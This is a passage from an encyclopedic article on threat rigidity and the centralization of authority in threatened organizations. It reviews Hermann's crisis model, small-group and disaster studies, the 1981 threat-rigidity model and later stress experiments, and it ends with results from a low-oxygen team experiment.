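# Threat rigidity and the centralization of authority in organizations facing crises

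## Early research on crisis and authority, 1950s to 1970s

Threat rigidity is the tendency of a threatened person, group or organization to narrow its information and control and to repeat familiar responses. The crisis-centralization thesis is a related claim that government decision-making becomes centralized in a crisis, and many of its proponents also say it should. Both ideas grew out of work by psychologists, sociologists and political scientists between the 1950s and the 1970s, much of it on Cold War confrontations and natural disasters.

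In 1960, an American U-2 spy plane came down inside the Soviet Union. According to public accounts that the political scientist Charles Hermann used in 1963, President Eisenhower and a small group from the National Security Council decided that the government would keep to a story prepared in advance and that only the State Department would issue statements. Although the choice of who would speak had been made at the highest level, the instruction reached the White House press secretary late, and an announcement went out that both the State Department and the space agency, NASA, would issue bulletins.

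Cases like this one raise the question of whether threatened organizations generally move decisions to the top, and whether doing so helps them.

### Crisis, threat, authority and routine

A threat is an event or condition that people expect to harm the vital interests of a person, group or organization. A crisis is narrower, but writers of the period applied the word to almost any urgent problem. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, Hermann argued that this loose usage was partly why the many case studies had produced so little cumulative knowledge. He proposed that a situation is a crisis when decision-makers perceive that it threatens their high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond and takes them by surprise.

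Each of the three elements can be present or absent, giving eight types of situation, and Hermann expected a different kind of decision from each. Korea in June 1950 had all three. President Truman first met his advisers about the North Korean attack on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early that Friday. The Berlin blockade of 1948 was as threatening and as urgent, but American officials had seen it coming. General Clay had proposed an airlift by early April, and when the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June, he called for one to start the next day. The Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China, both in 1949, were also threatening but left more time, and the American response went through many agencies and months of bargaining. On Hermann's account, the highest officials take over and bypass the usual procedures when a threat also leaves little time, not in response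 to threat alone. He offered these ideas as hypotheses with illustrations, but the distinction matters for later research because a firm in slow decline faces a threat without facing a crisis.

Hermann (1963) used "authority" to mean legitimate power, where one person or unit can get another to act by instructing it, and the rest of the organization accepts an obligation to comply. In *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises*, the sociologists Dynes and Quarantelli (1976) described routine. Most of the time, people follow established, standardized procedures, which show up as individual habits and traditional group actions. A crisis forces people to rework those procedures or invent new ones.

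Centralization is the movement of decision rights toward the top of an organization, or from local to central government. Researchers have often used the word for influence as well, so it has three meanings. Inside a team, it means that the leader's opinion counts for more in the group's decisions, which an experimenter can measure by counting whose suggestions the others accept. Inside an organization, it means that a decision a section head could once make now needs a director's signature. Between levels of government, it means that a national ministry takes over decisions that a city or province used to make. These changes don't always happen together. A national government can take powers from the provinces while its leader listens to more advisers than before, and a finding about four people in a laboratory is weak evidence about either change.

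Some of the oldest evidence concerns whole societies. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) recounts a 1940 study in which the sociologist Hertzler found that a period of stress or emergency had preceded practically every dictatorship examined, from Caesar's to Napoleon's. Because the study started with dictatorships, it left out emergencies that did not lead to one.

### Hermann's model of 1963

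Hermann's model dealt with decision rights inside organizations. He took from Richard Snyder, another political scientist, the observation that a crisis can either pull an organization together or damage it, but he sought to explain only the damage. He focused on the loss of viability, roughly an organization's capacity to pursue its goals and keep its members satisfied.

In the model, a crisis has four direct effects. Two of them depend on how cohesive the organization was beforehand. If it lacked cohesion, the crisis sharpens old conflicts and leads members to withdraw, which for Hermann covered absenteeism, resignations and missed deadlines. The third effect is that the organization uses fewer communication channels. Crises are often reported to flood leaders with information, but Hermann saw no contradiction, since the few channels that remain open may be overloaded.

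The fourth effect, a "contraction" of authority, is the one later writers took up. Hermann used the word for several changes. Authority may shift to higher levels, fewer people may share it regardless of rank, or the same people may have more occasions to use it.

Contraction then puts the people who hold authority under more stress than the crisis alone would. Hermann listed overtime, mistakes in routine tasks, rigid problem-solving, and neglected long-range projects as signs of this stress. Stressed leaders use still fewer communication channels, come into conflict with the rest of the organization, and alter its standards or goals, and some of them resign. Conflict and altered standards drive more members to withdraw. In the model, this withdrawal reinforces itself, because units that withdraw stop reporting upward, and units that hear little from above withdraw further.

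A crisis is by definition unfamiliar, so any response to it involves some trial and error. Leaders who no longer get feedback do not find out which of their attempts failed, and this is how a crisis that an organization might have survived comes to threaten its existence.

The best evidence from this period came from Dean Pruitt, a psychologist who studied problem-solving in a US government department. He found that the more danger a problem posed to American objectives, the higher the rank of the official who had to approve the response, and that officials under time pressure consulted fewer people. Both relationships were statistically significant. The sociologist Morris Janowitz added that subordinates can also push authority upward. As a military situation turns into a crisis, officers find it easier to say that a new problem lies outside their jurisdiction and needs orders from above.

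Much of Hermann's other evidence was anecdotal. In the first month of the First World War, General Joffre and the French General Staff held to their planned offensive and neglected the field commanders who tried to warn them of a German envelopment, which fits the model well. The example of the US Patent Office fits less well. It had a growing backlog and was losing trained examiners, so fewer people faced more decisions, but a backlog that builds up gradually hardly takes anyone by surprise. Hermann called the material illustrative and did not check how far each example met his own definition. Twelve years later, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975), in *Crisis Management*, a review of over a hundred studies for the US Office of Naval Research, noted that nobody had yet tested the model's hypotheses empirically.

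### Experiments on small groups

Laboratory work had by then produced evidence on the narrowest kind of centralization, influence within a team, and it pointed in two directions.

In 1958, Robert Hamblin had small groups play a game under time limits. In half of the groups, the scoring rules changed midway without warning, putting a high score out of reach. Leaders had more influence during the crisis than in normal play, and Driskell and Salas report that members accepted the leader's suggestions more readily. But Shapiro and Gilbert record that when the leader had no obvious solution, groups in crisis swapped the leader and the second-ranked member. Groups that faced no crisis kept their leader. Influence therefore concentrated in whoever seemed likely to solve the problem. The design matters to this result because the problem had no solution, which gave every leader a good chance of failing,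 and because the groups could change leaders at will, which the staff of a ministry or a company cannot do.

In 1955, John Lanzetta had found nearly the opposite when he compared four-person groups under different degrees of stress. As stress rose, members asked for one another's opinions more, held more general discussion, and competed less for leadership. Lanzetta concluded that stress had made the groups more democratic. Arguments and aggression also became rarer in his groups, whereas Hamblin's crisis groups showed more verbal antagonism than his other groups.

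E. Paul Torrance's studies of military teams fall between Hamblin's findings and Lanzetta's. Under stress, members became more willing to defer to the leader, as in Hamblin's study, but leaders also felt more need to ask for members' judgments. Such a team would appear more centralized if an observer counted the leader's accepted suggestions, and less so if the observer counted the leader's requests for advice. Hamblin and Torrance may well have seen different aspects of the same behavior. Lanzetta's result is harder to reconcile with theirs, because competition for leadership should have grown if leadership had come to matter more.

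According to Shapiro and Gilbert, Torrance also found that air crews in survival situations made more accurate decisions and adapted better when they disagreed about the task itself, and that they reached firmer agreement once they had decided. Disagreement that served someone's personal advancement was harmful. Low-status crew members were less willing to disagree even when they had the right answer, so a crew that defers to its captain risks losing information it needs.

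In 1963 Hermann cited Lanzetta's result as evidence against his own proposition that stress on leaders breeds conflict. He offered two possible explanations. The first drew on Torrance: leaders may delegate under mild stress and centralize under acute stress, in which case Lanzetta had not put his groups under enough stress. The second was that a unit inside an organization has rival units to quarrel with, while a laboratory group does not. Both are reasonable guesses, but without an independent measure of where acute stress begins, the first can be made to fit any finding. Shapiro and Gilbert still listed the point at which more stress begins to do harm, and the effectiveness of different organizational structures, among the things research had not established. There was therefore still no tested answer by 1975 to the question of whether centralization helps.

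### Disaster field studies

Sociologists who went to disaster sites saw yet another pattern. By 1976, the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University had made some 300 field studies, based largely on long interviews with officials and, in some cases, on direct observation in emergency operating centers. Dynes and Quarantelli used this material and the wider literature to draw up a long inventory of propositions about how organizations make decisions in emergencies, and concluded that decision-making becomes more diffuse overall. In their account, the number of decisions rises, especially at the lower levels. People act on their own, commit staff and equipment quickly, and often get approval afterwards. The sections that matter most to the emergency gain autonomy, and others lose it.

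According to the same inventory, the highest-ranking person available takes the high-priority decisions, which resembles Hermann's claim. The two claims are compatible given the decisions each kind of organization faced. A government deciding whether to go to war faces one enormous choice that only a few people can make. A police force after a tornado faces hundreds of small, urgent choices at once, in places its chief cannot see. In such an organization, the few largest decisions can move up the hierarchy while most move down, and a researcher who studies only the chief's office or only the street will miss one of these shifts. But Dynes and Quarantelli held that diffuse decision-making leaves the parts of an organization poorly coordinated.

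The inventory also has limits. It began with a close analysis of only four events, two natural disasters and two civil disturbances, and some of its entries conflict. In the summary, members consult less before they act, but in one of the propositions, consultation within groups increases. Most of the evidence also comes from emergencies in which nearly everyone agreed on the goal, which is not the case in international confrontations.

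### How crisis decision units go wrong

In 1977, Carolyne Smart and Ilan Vertinsky accepted Hermann's claim that authority contracts in a crisis and asked why the small group left in charge may then decide badly. Part of their answer was the group's small size. Each member feels more responsible for a possible failure, and the added stress narrows attention, so the group considers fewer options and favors the short term. Fewer people must also handle more messages, and they cope by dropping, delaying or filtering some of them. These messages have already passed through the hierarchy, and Smart and Vertinsky cite a calculation by the economist Anthony Downs that a message climbing through six levels may lose 98 percent of its content.

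In a crisis, leaders tend to pick people they trust to advise them, which produces a close, like-minded group. Such groups are prone to what the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink, the habit of seeking agreement at the expense of testing reality. Standard procedures also cause problems when officials treat a new situation as a familiar one, a point later developed in the threat-rigidity model of 1981. Lack of preparation makes all of these problems worse, because surprise raises stress.

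Smart and Vertinsky proposed ways to improve decisions within the small group that takes charge in a crisis, rather than ways to keep authority from contracting to it. They recommended bringing in outside experts before opinion settles, rotating the role of devil's advocate, and keeping a second set of procedures for crises, with fixed rules for switching to it. They acknowledged that consulting more people takes time and adds to the overload. But two cases suggested that a small group could improve. Virtually the same circle of American officials planned the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and handled the missile crisis there the following year, and most observers regarded their handling of the missile crisis as a model of good judgment. Smart and Vertinsky also pointed out that when leaders decide badly, poor execution further down can protect the organization from the consequences.

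## The threat-rigidity model of 1981

By the late 1970s, researchers had separate explanations for how frightened people, stressed teams and organizations in crisis behave. In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that all three react to threat in much the same way. They defined threat rigidity as a "general tendency for individuals, groups, and organizations to behave rigidly in threatening situations" (quoted in Martins's 2017 doctoral dissertation on the theory, *Threat Rigidity*).

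The threat-rigidity model was based entirely on existing research. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, an online summary of the 1981 paper, this research included experiments on stress in individuals, research on cohesion and conformity in groups, and studies of crisis and retrenchment in organizations. The model is therefore a proposal about how those findings fit together.

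### From threat to familiar response

The sequence starts with a change in the environment that threatens someone's vital interests. The threat restricts information, as people attend to a narrower field, use fewer channels, and describe what they see in simpler terms. It also constricts control by concentrating influence among fewer people, usually those higher in the hierarchy. Both changes push the person, group or organization toward its dominant response, the one it has learned best or uses most habitually in that type of situation.

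The 1981 diagram, which Martins reproduces, has two feedback loops. If that response reduces the threat, the pressure that narrowed information and control eases. If it makes the threat worse, the narrowing continues and the organization repeats itself with even less information than before. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton thus allowed for recovery as well as damage, which Hermann had not done in 1963.

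Martins points out that the paper uses one name for two kinds of familiar behavior. Under threat, an organization can continue its current practice or return to an older one. Suppose a hospital has recently let nurses discharge patients, and in an epidemic it gives that decision back to senior doctors. The hospital has fallen back on a well-learned response, but a researcher who measures rigidity as the absence of change would count it as flexible.

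The model also leaves the order of events unclear. Its diagram shows restriction of information and constriction of control in parallel. Martins argues that information narrows first and that leaders then tighten control, partly to stop sensitive news from leaking. In a survey of 210 foreign-trade professionals in Brazil, Martins found strong relationships among the parts of the model, but a survey of this kind can't establish which came first. The reverse order is just as plausible, because when fewer people take part in a decision, what the others know tends to be left out.

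### Individuals: anxiety and arousal

In individuals, the process works through anxiety and physical arousal. An anxious person notices less at the edge of attention. The UIA encyclopedia entry *Perceptual narrowing* describes an apparent loss of peripheral vision under many forms of stress, and notes that people also use the term metaphorically for neglecting whatever seems marginal to the main worry. Arousal makes a person more likely to give the best-learned response.

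A puzzle devised by the psychologist Abraham Luchins in the 1940s shows what this rigidity can look like. Participants have three jars and must measure out a given amount of water. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 units, and then pour off 3 units twice. After solving several problems with the same method, participants get jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The old method still works, but so does subtracting 3 from 23, and many people never notice the shortcut. In 1952, Emory Cowen reported that people under psychological stress kept using the long method more than others did.

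The same mechanism can help a pilot whose engine fails, because the drill they have practiced hundreds of times comes to mind first and they have little need for alternatives. Whether arousal improves or damages performance depends largely on whether the best-learned response is the right one.

Psych Safety notes that most of the individual-level evidence behind the 1981 paper dates from the 1940s and 1950s. Experiments from that period mainly show how people respond to brief, mild threats. A student who fears looking foolish over a puzzle can walk away in an hour, while a director whose company may close has months to worry, but also has time to sleep on a decision or ask for advice.

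Constriction of control has no obvious counterpart at the individual level, because a single person has no hierarchy along which influence could move. The experiments on individuals support the claims about attention and habit, but they cannot support a claim about who gets to decide.

### Groups: cohesion and pressure for uniformity

The earlier findings conflicted most on groups. Hamblin reported stronger leadership under stress, while Lanzetta reported the opposite. Staw and colleagues started from cohesion, which is how much members value belonging to the group. There was plenty of evidence that shared danger increases it. *Workers Under Stress*, a review of research on work pressure and cohesion, lists studies from the 1940s to the 1960s, including one of bomber crews who grew closer when they believed their safety depended on one another. It also describes Stanley Schachter's finding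 that anxious people generally seek company. Schachter suggested that anxiety makes people want to compare themselves with others, and that being in a group can calm them.

In the model, cohesion then leads to pressure for uniformity. Members who value the group more have more to lose by disagreeing with it. They play down unusual views, ignore solutions that differ from the emerging consensus, and give more weight to the members who already dominate. Restriction of information and constriction of control arise together, and members may experience them as loyalty and good teamwork.

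The later steps have less support than the first. Lanzetta's groups became more cohesive under stress, and *Workers Under Stress* treats them as evidence that threat increases cohesion. But the groups also became more democratic, which counts against the link from cohesion to concentrated influence.

Later evidence on uniformity is more favorable. Griffin, Tesluk and Jacobs (1995), in *Bargaining cycles and work-related attitudes*, found that teachers surveyed in the year of their district's contract negotiations held more similar attitudes toward bargaining issues than teachers at other stages of the cycle. The model predicts agreement when a group faces a clear outside opponent, as teachers do in contract talks. However, the finding concerns opinions, and a union whose members agree may still be quite democratic.

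### When threatened groups fall apart

According to the 1981 paper, a group's response to a threat depends on where its members think the threat came from and whether they expect to overcome it. If they blame an outside cause and expect to succeed, they become more cohesive, support the existing leader and press one another to conform. If they blame the group's own failings or don't expect to succeed, cohesion falls, members dissent, the leader's position becomes unstable and control loosens. Psych Safety observes that people usually forget this second half of the paper's account.

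The model predicts that a threatened group will close ranks only if it blames an outside cause and expects to overcome the threat. If the group blames itself or expects to fail, the model predicts the opposite. Citing the paper for the claim that threatened teams rally around their leaders therefore leaves out three of the four combinations of blame and expectation.

This branch of the model explains well why some leaders in Hamblin's crisis groups lost their place, which would be surprising if threat simply strengthened leaders. The cause of the crisis lay outside the group, but members had little reason to expect success, and under the 1981 model leadership should then become unstable.

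This flexibility makes the model hard to disprove. If a group tightens, a researcher can say that its members blamed outsiders, and if it loosens, that they blamed themselves. The prediction can be tested only if the researcher measures blame and expectations before seeing how the group behaves. Expectations can also change during a crisis. A team that rallies behind its manager in the first week, when victory seems likely, may turn on the manager by the tenth, so a study that observed the team only once would support one half of the model or the other, depending on the timing.

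If members rally only when they blame outsiders and expect to win, a leader who wants to keep control has reason to present a problem as an outside attack and to sound confident of beating it, whatever the real cause. Openly admitting internal failure may bring out the dissent that the group needs, but it puts the leader at risk.

### Threat as a cause of groupthink

The agreement-seeking that Janis called groupthink closely resembles the behavior of a group that has united under threat. Janis put cohesion near the start of the process, arguing that close-knit groups suppress criticism and so make poor decisions. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton observed that every case on which Janis had built the theory also involved an external threat. They argued that the threat may come first and that cohesion may be partly a result of it. They cited an experiment in which raising a group's cohesiveness did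 not worsen its decisions in the way Janis had predicted.

The two accounts differ on which committees are at risk, and when. A committee of old friends is at risk even in calm times if cohesion starts the process. If threat starts it, the old friends may be fairly safe until something goes wrong, and a committee of near-strangers may be in danger once it does.

Janis's cases cannot show whether threat or cohesion causes groupthink, because both are present in every case. Smart and Vertinsky compared the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis, when the same circle did better although the threat was if anything greater. Their comparison suggests that neither a close-knit group nor a serious threat can be sufficient for groupthink.

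The disagreement with Janis is also narrower than it first appears. *Effects of Dominance on Group Decision Making* (Callaway, Marriott and Esser, 1985) describes Janis's original 1972 proposal as essentially a theory of stress reduction, in which cohesive groups make decisions less stressful by suppressing critical inquiry. On that reading, stress already prompts the suppression in Janis's theory, and cohesion determines how the group relieves the stress.

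In a better test, published in 1992, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues varied threat and cohesion separately. They used group labels to change how cohesive the groups were, and they varied a threat to members' self-esteem. They obtained the poor decisions associated with groupthink. Threat and cohesion each affected some of the symptoms that members reported, but neither changed the effect of the other. This supports Staw and colleagues' claim that threat matters in its own right. It does not support them if they meant that cohesion has no effect of its own. A threat to a student's self-esteem is also very different from the prospect of war.

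Choi and Kim (1999), summarizing the laboratory work, concluded that external threat, particularly time pressure, appears to promote groupthink and defective decisions. This complicates the link to threat, because short decision time is one of the features that distinguish a crisis from a threat in Hermann's scheme. Some of the effects attributed to threat in these experiments may come from having to hurry, in which case a company in slow decline would be less prone to groupthink than a cabinet in a missile crisis. The evidence is thin in any case. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* counted fewer than two dozen empirical investigations since Janis first published his model.

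### Organizations: overload, rules and cost-cutting

For an organization, a threat usually means scarce resources, stronger competition or a shrinking market. *Threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), a set of study notes on the paper, lists three responses.

Information narrows in a crisis because communication channels overload. More messages travel upward, but the people at the top have no more time to read them. This leads them to ask for shorter reports, discuss problems in simpler terms and rely more on what they already know, even if nobody is anxious.

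Control tightens through centralization and through formalization, which is a greater reliance on written rules and procedures. The two often occur together and both make behavior less varied, but they work differently. Requiring the finance director to sign every purchase above a certain sum centralizes the decision by moving it upward. A fixed purchasing procedure is a form of formalization that takes discretion away from everyone, including the finance director, at least until someone changes the rule.

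Organizations also try to conserve resources by cutting costs and improving efficiency. This can keep a firm in business, but the easiest things to cut are often those that bring in no money that year, such as research, training and spare staff, which are also the most likely sources of a new response.

At the organizational level, the evidence for the threat-rigidity model came from studies of crisis and retrenchment, including Hermann's model. Unlike the laboratory work, this evidence describes real organizations under pressure. But Hermann's hypotheses were still untested in 1975, so part of the support was only a proposal.

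The model's prediction for organizations can also conflict with its prediction for groups, because an executive committee is both a small group and the top of an organization. If its members blame their own strategy for falling sales, the model predicts quarrels and loosening control at the group level but centralization at the organizational level. Both could happen at once, with a divided committee taking decisions away from everyone below it, but the model still gives two answers to whether the company will become more centralized.

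### When the familiar response is the right one

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton called the threat-rigidity effect two-edged, because it increases both an organization's potential to survive and its potential to fail. A response that worked before may be exactly right if the environment changes incrementally, but if the change is radical, earlier learning no longer applies and the familiar response makes the threat worse.

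Sales at a hypothetical typewriter manufacturer fall by 15 percent in a year. The managing director starts approving all spending personally and asks for a one-page monthly report on orders, cash and stock. The company stops work on new products and offers discounts to its established office customers, as it did in the last downturn.

If the cause is a recession, the customers still want typewriters and have only put off buying them. Discounts bring some orders forward, and the savings sustain the firm until demand returns. The one-page report leaves out much, but little of it would have changed the decision. Central approval saves time because the director already knows what to do and would gain little from a debate. As the threat recedes, the director can hand back spending decisions and restart development.

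Now suppose sales have fallen because offices are switching to word processors. The director sees the same 15 percent drop and takes the same steps. The repair staff, who visit customers every day, have watched the new machines arrive, but the monthly report doesn't include what they know. One of the canceled projects was an electronic model. The discounts go to customers who are leaving for good, so sales keep falling, and the director responds by making deeper cuts and requiring personal approval for even smaller purchases.

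In the first few months, the two companies look the same from the director's office. Employees lower down know what distinguishes them, but the response to the threat has kept that knowledge from reaching the director. Trying the familiar response first is less dangerous than closing the channels that would reveal its failure. A director who made the same cuts but kept meeting the repair staff would be more likely to notice the difference in time.

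Later writers have often dropped this condition. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing for Resilience*, note that threat rigidity has acquired a pejorative meaning its originators clearly did not intend. They argue that a rigid response can work when the threat is minor and the environment has not fundamentally changed, but can be disastrous when the threat is especially large or novel. Their version considers both size and novelty, whereas the 1981 argument depends mainly on novelty. For example, a city on a river that floods every decade may have an excellent drill for a severe flood, while an old firm may have no useful habits for responding to a minor threat such as a small competitor with a new technology.

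Martins goes further and argues that rigid responses are entirely counterproductive, because a crisis by its nature differs from earlier threats and would be less threatening if an old solution could safely deal with it. This claim is too strong, since organizations can face grave danger from events they understand well. A recession, for example, can bankrupt a typewriter company that knows how to respond but does so too late. The argument holds only if the definition of a crisis excludes familiar events.

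Sutcliffe and Vogus raise a different objection, that researchers have treated rigidity as the inevitable result of threat. They argue that organizations with broad skills and confidence in their ability to cope can respond to adversity by considering more information and passing decisions to whoever knows most about the problem. If they are right, the typewriter company's fate depends partly on the skills and confidence it had before sales fell, which the 1981 sequence leaves out.

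### Is it one effect or three?

The 1981 model covers three levels, so "threat" needs to mean roughly the same thing at each. In the studies behind the paper, the word could refer to an upsetting experiment, danger to an air crew or a shrinking budget. Staw and colleagues acknowledged that these studies used overlapping rather than equivalent notions of threat and control, and that this made their own conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

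Researchers have since tried to separate the meanings. Barnett and Pratt (2000), whose work Martins discusses, distinguished imminent threats from long-term ones. In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) separated threats that reduce an organization's control from threats of likely loss. Either can occur without the other. A new regulation may restrict a firm's decisions without costing it money, and a bad harvest may cost a food company a great deal while leaving its managers in full control. In their literature review, *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) still ask researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses.

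Even a consistent definition would not establish the parallel between levels. Kozlowski and Klein (2000) call the 1981 paper the most commonly cited example of a homologous multilevel model, in which the same relationships hold for individuals, groups and organizations. They add that nobody had tested it as such, and that they knew of no published test of any fully homologous model in organizational research. They also warn that such models can become trite. For example, the claim that goals influence performance at every level may be true, but it is too general to be of much use to a manager.

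A proper test would need comparable measures of information, control and habit at all three levels, from many people in many groups in many organizations. It would also have to run for a long time. Kozlowski and Klein note that lower-level processes generally change faster than higher-level ones, so a person's attention might narrow within minutes while an organization takes months to change its reporting lines. Researchers who measured everything in the same week could find rigid people in an organization that had not yet changed, and wrongly conclude that the levels are unrelated.

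The levels may not depend on each other. A company of calm people can become rigid because its reports are too short and its rules too strict. A company of anxious people may respond flexibly if their habits differ, with an engineer falling back on testing and a salesperson on calling customers, and someone combines what they find. Evidence that anxious individuals cling to old habits is therefore weak evidence about whether a threatened organization will centralize. The organizational claim needs separate evidence, and it could be true even if the individual one were false.

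## Experiments on influence in small teams, 1985 onward

The threat-rigidity model predicts that a threatened team will consider less information and concentrate control in fewer people, but either can happen without the other. A leader may consult everyone while the whole team overlooks the same warning, or may read every report and then make every decision alone. From 1985 onward, researchers tried to measure the two effects separately.

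### Management games and laboratory groups

Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making under Threat*, observed 24 groups playing a management simulation called the Tycoon game. Groups under threat used less information, as the model predicts, but influence within them did not become more centralized. With only 24 groups, the study may have been too small to detect an effect on influence. Still, the threat was strong enough to reduce the groups' use of information, so any effect on influence was probably weaker or harder to measure.

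In *To Centralize or Not to Centralize* (1989), Linda Argote, Marlene Turner and Mark Fichman reported a laboratory study of how uncertainty and threat affect a group's structure and performance. Later researchers cite it in opposite ways, so it is weak support for either side. Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, cites it as an example of research on threat constricting control, whereas Zhang, Livneh and colleagues (2017), in *Shocking the Crowd*, list it among the experiments that found no centralization under threat. The distinction between uncertainty and threat is still useful, because a team that doesn't understand its situation has a reason to ask around, while a team in familiar danger may only need someone to give orders.

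### The tear-gas experiment

In 1991, Driskell and Salas tested the centralization hypothesis against an alternative. If stress centralizes a team, subordinates should defer more to the leader, and the leader should pay less attention to them. If stress instead makes everyone want more information, both leaders and subordinates should become more willing to accept a teammate's suggestions.

The experimenters randomly assigned 78 male students at a US Navy technical school to one of four conditions. Each student sat alone in a room and met a partner over closed-circuit television. Some met a Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others met a Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. Both partners were on videotape, so that nobody's manner or tone could affect the result.

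The pair then viewed 25 slides, each with two checkerboard patterns, and judged which pattern contained more white. The participant made a first choice, saw the partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The experimenters had picked patterns that people chose about equally often, so neither answer was clearly correct, and they arranged for the partner to disagree on most slides. They measured resistance to the partner's influence by how often a participant kept his own answer after a disagreement.

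Participants in the stress conditions expected a tear-gas drill during the task. The room had warning signs and exhaust vents, and the students knew such drills from their training and disliked them. No gas was released. The experimenters also told these participants that only their own final score would count as the team's score. Afterwards, these participants reported feeling more excited and panicky than the others.

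| Participant's rank | Share of own answers kept, no stress | Share kept, stress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than partner | .570 | .411 | −.159 |
| Higher than partner | .733 | .595 | −.138 |
| Gap between ranks | .163 | .184 | +.021 |

As expected, participants who outranked their partner kept their own answer more often than those of lower rank, in about 73% of disagreements compared with 57% without stress. Stress lowered both figures by similar amounts.

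Under centralization, subordinates should give way more often, so the first row would look much as it does, but the second row would move in the opposite direction. The higher-ranked participants in fact became less resistant. If they had become more resistant by the same amount, their figure would have risen from .733 to .871, and the gap between the ranks, which grew from .163 to .184, would have grown to .460.

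When the effect of stress depends on rank, statisticians call the pattern an interaction. The F value for an interaction compares the variation it explains with the ordinary variation between people in the same condition, and chance alone produces values around 1. Here F was 0.073 (p = .79), so the data showed almost no sign that stress affected the two ranks differently. The separate effects of rank (F = 25.46) and stress (F = 18.35) were both large.

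Stress clearly changed behavior in the same direction for both ranks, so the lack of an interaction between stress and rank counts against centralization. It would prove little if stress had affected neither rank. With about 20 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small difference between the ranks. Even with such a difference, the results would contradict the prediction that leaders stop listening, because the higher-ranked participants listened more under stress.

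Under stress, the Seaman's influence over a partner grew proportionally more than the Lieutenant's did. Higher-ranked participants adopted the Seaman's answer in about 27 percent of disagreements without stress and 41 percent with it. Lower-ranked participants adopted the Lieutenant's answer in 43 percent of disagreements without stress and 59 percent with it.

### What pairs on a screen leave out

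Driskell and Salas suggested two reasons why stress made people more receptive. People who are unsure of their judgment compare it with someone else's, and they may do this more when a mistake would have serious consequences. They may also want to share the blame. The design can't separate the effect of the threat of gas from this second motive, because the stressed participants were also solely responsible for the team's score. That responsibility alone might well have led them to seek a second opinion.

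The experiment also gave every participant, whatever his rank, the final say on every slide, and the videotaped partner could neither argue nor take over. The experiment could therefore show whether people listened, but not whether a leader would take decisions away from others. Because the patterns gave no basis for a correct answer, participants lost nothing by giving way, whereas a pilot who can read the altimeter has better grounds for resisting a mistaken colleague.

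Driskell and Salas noted that their results might depend on team size. The leader of a pair has one source of advice, while the head of a large organization has many and may fall back on a few trusted ones. Stress might therefore make small teams more receptive to advice and still centralize large organizations. They also noted that participants could not prevent the tear gas by answering well, whereas good work in a cockpit emergency removes the danger. They did not know whether crews would respond differently to that kind of stress.

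Greater deference by subordinates, the half of the centralization hypothesis that the evidence supported, can be dangerous by itself. In a simulator study that Driskell and Salas cite, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach to landing, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control. Training only subordinates to speak up may not solve the problem, because in an earlier study by Katz, higher-status members responded to newly assertive colleagues with considerable hostility. Driskell and Salas therefore recommended training both higher-status and lower-status members.

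### Losing sight of the team

Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, proposed that stress narrows attention in teams as it does in individuals, so that members stop thinking about the group's task and concentrate on their own part of it. In their experiment, stress did narrow this team perspective, and teams with a weaker perspective performed worse. Controlling statistically for team perspective made the effect of stress on performance much smaller.

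That pattern suggests that stress harms performance largely by drawing people's attention away from the team. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who find a task easy may both perform well and have attention to spare for their teammates. But it suggests how a team can lose information even when every member is working hard. For example, a navigator absorbed in fuel calculations may not mention a change in the weather that only the pilot could have used.

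Ellis (2003), in *The Effects of Acute Stressors on Transactive Memory and Shared Mental Models*, found that stress in temporary project teams was associated with weaker development of both transactive memory and shared mental models. Transactive memory is a team's shared awareness of who knows what, and a shared mental model is a common understanding of the work. The members of a team with poor transactive memory may have all the facts the team needs but not use them in a decision, because nobody knows whom to ask.

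*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports on a simulated conflict between groups that disagreed about values and competed for scarce resources. Groups whose sense of threat rose sharply became worse at solving problems, whether or not they had also become more cohesive. Groups with high and rising cohesion also became worse, even without a large increase in threat. These results do not show whether leaders gained influence.

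### The low-oxygen experiment

The strongest laboratory evidence that threat centralizes control comes from Kamphuis, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO. Kamphuis considered tasks such as the checkerboard slides too simple to show how teams work, and realistic simulations such as the Tycoon game too hard to control. Kamphuis therefore helped build a software platform to avoid both problems.

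Twenty-six teams of three civilians planned the evacuation of a group from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, another handled logistics, and the third led the team as head of operations. Messages arrived throughout the task from patrols, local people and radio stations, and each member received facts that the others lacked. For example, the logistics officer might learn that a mountain pass thought to be held by rebels was safe. This would help the team only if the information reached whoever was choosing the route.

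Half of the teams worked under threat. They sat in a climatic chamber, believing that they were in a study of performance at high altitude and that the oxygen might fall to the level found at 6,000 meters. A physician warned them of headaches, heart palpitations, vomiting and fainting, but the oxygen level never changed.

| What the researchers measured | How | Result under threat | Effect size (d) |
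|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to less obvious relevant messages | Computer log | Lower | 0.72 |
| Overview of the situation | Self-report | Lower | 1.03 |
| Leader's control | Self-report | Higher | 1.17 |
| Participative leadership | Self-report | Lower | 0.76 |
| Deliberation | Content of e-mails | Lower | 1.05 |
| Coordination | Computer log | Lower | 0.90 |
| Supporting behavior | Computer log | Lower | 0.71 |
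| Errors in the evacuation plan | Count | Higher | 2.06 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two sets of teams in standard deviations. Values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large, so a difference of 2.06 in errors is very large. The results for attention to messages, participative leadership and supporting behavior are less secure. They are statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, but would not be in the usual two-sided test.

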